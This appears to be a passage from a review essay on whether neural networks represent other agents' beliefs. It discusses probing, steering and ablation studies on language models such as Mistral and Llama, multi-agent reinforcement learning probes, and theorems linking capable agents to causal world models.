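| a probe can decode the robot's belief | no | possibly | yes | yes |
| changing the decoded state changes the predicted box | no | no | yes | yes |
| the decoded state combines with a separate goal | no | no | no | yes |

### Decoding what Noor believes

A language model passes text through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from one word to another. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, recorded the activity of these heads in Mistral-7B, a small open model, as it read short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model then read a statement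 about which milk was in the pitcher. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor believed it:

$$\hat y = \sigma(xW + b)$$

Here $x$ is the head's activity, $W$ and $b$ are the weights the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The probe could predict whether the statement was true from the activity of many heads. It could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but for a few in the middle layers it was right more than 80% of the time on stories it had not trained on.

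Noor believes the statement if it names almond milk and she saw the swap, or if it names oat milk and she didn't. If a head encoded the milk named and whether Noor saw the swap only as separate facts, a probe of this kind could be right in at most three of the four cases, or 75%. The best heads reached 80%, so they had probably already combined the two facts.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in models that also process images and video encode a character's belief in this way. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, irrelevant changes in wording can alter a model's representation of another person's belief, while its representation of the facts stays fairly stable.

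### Decoding where an agent will go

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, unlike language models, may never encounter a description of anyone's beliefs or intentions. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. They used a probe to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark each of the others would end up covering. The probe was right 50% to 70% of the time when it used activity from the first hidden layer, compared with 33% by chance. It was less accurate when it used the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information more explicit.

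Matiisen and colleagues describe this as modelling intentions, but their label for an intention is the landmark where the other agent finished. A network that encoded which landmark each agent was nearest to could provide the probe with much of the same information without representing a goal. Fixed habits can also inflate the score. In one run of the standard training method, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict that agent's landmark almost perfectly without using the network's activity. For the main results, Matiisen and colleagues prevented such habits by shuffling the order of the agents in each episode.

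Matiisen and colleagues didn't test whether the agents used the decoded information, but they gave agents trained with the standard method two new partners that always went to fixed landmarks. One agent completed the task in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, and in 2% when a different landmark was free. These agents had apparently learned to rely on one another's habits. Shuffling improved performance with new partners, so this failure is weak evidence about the agents that were probed.

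### Steering the answer

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral's answers depended on the activity they had decoded. While the model answered questions, they pushed the activity of the most informative heads in a chosen direction $\theta$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,s\,\theta$$

The number $s$ is how much the activity normally varies in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. These are the results when the model had to choose what the character believed:

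| Direction of the push | Correct, true-belief stories | Correct, false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 33% |
| random | 97% | 33% |
| "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% |
| "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

The direction that encoded only the character's belief had almost no effect, although a probe could read the belief from it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have masked it. The direction that encoded a false belief doubled the model's accuracy on false-belief stories.

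Pushing the model towards "false belief" could simply make it more willing to give answers that contradict the facts, without making it better at working out who believes what. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true-belief stories from 73% to 63%. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Mistral's share rose from 31% to 58%, but Mistral started with a strong bias towards answers that match the facts, so weakening that bias may account for much of the gain.

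Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues is more relevant to mentalizing because it links beliefs to actions. They took the direction they had found with questions about beliefs and applied it to questions about what the character would do. On false-belief stories, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%. The same activity therefore seems to influence both a model's answers about beliefs and its predictions of actions. By contrast, changing the explicit belief estimates in Doering and colleagues' pedestrian network hardly affected the destinations it predicted.

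### Damaging a few weights

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) rather than its activity. They estimated which weights had the greatest effect on answers to theory-of-mind questions, and excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text. They then replaced each selected weight with the average of the unselected ones in the same part of the network. In Llama-3-8B, this changed no more than 0.003% of the weights, but average accuracy on eight kinds of question fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. On false-belief questions about containers with unexpected contents, it fell from 66% to 32%. Random changes had no such effect.

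This is weak evidence about beliefs, because the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on a test of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the mechanism that represents word positions. Similarly, turning off the lights in the two-box room would ruin the tracking observer's predictions without showing how it represents the robot.

The results also vary a good deal across tasks and models. In a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions, accuracy on the unexpected-contents questions rose from 87.5% to 96%, even though average accuracy fell. For each model, Wu and colleagues reported the most harmful of about 25 settings, so the figures exaggerate the typical effect. They found no harmful setting for Jamba, a model that handles word positions differently.

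### Tracing Carla's coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B answers questions about simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To say what Carla believes the cup contains, the model appears to take four steps:

1. It gives each character, object and drink an internal label for whether it came first or second.
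2. It attaches the labels of the character and the object to the drink, so that "coffee" carries the labels for Carla and the cup.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks for the drink with matching labels and retrieves that drink's own label, "second drink".
4. It uses this label to look back at the story again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a "lookback". They tested the last step by copying activity from a run on a second story, in which Carla acted first and her drink was tea, into a run on the original story. If the copied activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

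The model answered "beer" when Prakash and colleagues copied the activity from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they copied it from after layer 56. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, so that answer would be hard to explain unless the model was using a label in the earlier layers. The researchers ran each such experiment on 80 pairs of stories.

When a story also states that Bob can observe Carla, the model seems to use another lookback to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

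This is much more detailed than a successful probe, but it is less clear that the mechanism concerns beliefs. Nobody in these stories has a false belief, because each character handles a different object and the right answer about an unseen action is "unknown". "What did Carla put in the cup?" has the same answer as the question about her belief, so the model might use the same labels to answer both. The prompt also included the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the model didn't have to supply it. Prakash and colleagues report finding the mechanism with BigToM too, which contains Noor's story and includes false beliefs.

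### Anna's blue cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied cases in which belief and fact conflict. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the fact. The researchers looked for a small part of the model's activity that would change the answer about Anna when replaced with the corresponding part from another story. They found one, but replacing it changed answers about the real colour almost as effectively (87% to 95%, depending on the model). They call this part a "value slot", which holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is believed or real.

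A different part of the activity, at the end of the question, determines that choice. Steele and colleagues call this part a "router". When they copied in the router from a context about someone's belief about another colour, the answer switched from red to blue. The answer always switched to the colour in Anna's belief rather than the colour in the context the router came from. When they deleted the router from an otherwise ordinary run of the model OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero.

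The study also illustrates the gap between decoding and use. In one model, a probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour word described Anna's belief or reality, but the value slot, which controlled the colour in the answer, did not distinguish between the two.

*Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in the Pythia family of models and follows them through training. As the models became better at answering questions about beliefs, disabling these heads had a larger effect.

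None of these tracing studies shows a belief combining with a goal to produce a predicted action. Steele and colleagues state that they did not test action prediction. In a companion paper, they report that models use the same arrangement of slot and router for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. The models may therefore treat "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much as they treat "in the film, the cup is blue". Mentalizing doesn't require a dedicated mechanism, so the models may still be mentalizing, but finding the slot and router is not enough to establish that they are.

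### A belief or something like it?

A variable decoded from an observer network may correlate with a robot's belief without representing it. If the robot always learns where an object is by seeing it, a probe for its belief could instead be reading where it last saw the object. A case in which a trusted colleague radios the robot that the object has moved would distinguish the two. If the decoded variable and the observer's prediction both changed after the message, the network would be tracking more than what the robot saw.

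Steele and colleagues made a similar comparison between stories that state what Anna believes and stories in which the model has to infer her belief from what she saw. In models without instruction training, the part of the activity that controlled answers to one kind of story was 74% to 97% as effective at controlling answers to the other. The slot therefore holds more than a record of what Anna saw, but it isn't specific to beliefs, because it also holds real colours.

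One problem with interventions is that they may put a network into states it would never enter by itself. A strong enough intervention could make the coin-tosser name the left box every time, but this would show only that an engineer can force an answer. Zhu and colleagues' interventions did lead Mistral to give more invalid answers. A flexible search may also find activity that can control the answer even though the network doesn't normally use it.

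Researchers have several replies to the concern that interventions put a network into unnatural states. Zhu and colleagues compared their pushes with random ones, which had little effect. Prakash and colleagues copied activity from real runs and correctly predicted an odd result, the answer "beer". Steele and colleagues limited their search to simple linear parts of the activity, and the effect of deleting the router suggests that the network relies on it in ordinary runs. These replies only partly address the concern, because activity copied from one real run into another can still create a combination that neither run would produce. One of Steele and colleagues' checks failed in the Qwen models, which they attribute to slightly unnatural states.

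### From robust choices to a causal model

All these methods examine one network at a time. Two theorems instead show what an agent must have learned, given how well it behaves. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making optimal decisions when its environment changes. They prove that anyone who knew the agent's decisions under a large enough set of changes could work out the causes and probabilities that affect its reward.

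The two-box room shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an observer earns a point for waiting at the box the robot chooses, and the robot last saw the object on the left. An experimenter announces that, with probability $p$, someone will override the robot and send it right. Waiting on the left is then better only if

$$0.9(1-p) > 0.1(1-p) + p$$

which means that $p$ must be below 4/9, or about 0.44. If the robot's natural probability of going left were 80% instead of 90%, the switching point would be 0.375. Someone who knew only when an optimal observer changed boxes could therefore calculate how reliably the robot goes left. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model.

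The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must choose well under every mixture of a broad class of changes to its environment, including changes to variables it can't observe, and its best decision must depend on the state of the environment. Its decision can't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, which excludes a robot that reacts to the observer. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on agents whose decisions have such effects. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments, in which a cause can vary without changing the expected reward. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate, and the model's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

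Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They estimate the environment's probabilities by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals, since its choice shows which goal is more achievable. If an action really leads to a certain result with probability $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

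$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 if the agent can manage 11 subgoals in sequence, and about 0.045 if it can manage 101. Richens and colleagues also prove that this method doesn't work for an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step, because its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities.

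These results are relevant to Riemer and colleagues' argument that an explicit model adds nothing. A capable enough agent trained without such a model still encodes the information it would contain. But the theorems don't show that the agent stores this information in any particular form, or that it consults a model when it acts. The theorems would also hold for a lookup table that lists the right choice for every case, so they can't replace probes and interventions.

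### Must a capable agent model beliefs?

Neither paper proves that an agent that does well among other agents must have learned a model of their beliefs. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but other agents' beliefs are hidden. If the other agents are part of such an environment and their behaviour depends only on what is visible, the theorem implies that a capable agent can predict their effects on the environment. This is at most behavioural theory of mind. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, which may not hold if the other agents are learning.

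The 2024 theorem comes closer, because it allows causes that the agent can't observe. Whether these include the robot's belief depends on how someone describes the environment. The description must include every cause shared by two or more of its variables. But if the belief affects only which box the robot opens, the description can omit the belief and connect what the robot saw directly to its choice. The theorem then guarantees only a behaviour rule.

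Suppose instead that the belief also affects what the robot tells a second robot, and that what the robot saw doesn't fully determine the belief. The belief is then a common cause of both actions and belongs in the description. If both actions affected an observer's reward, the observer could choose well under every relevant change, including direct changes to the belief, only if it had learned how the belief produces them. This extension follows the theorem's conditions, but Richens and Everitt don't state or prove it for other agents' minds. It also assumes that the robot has a definite belief that an experimenter could change independently of everything else, and Dennett would not grant this in every case.
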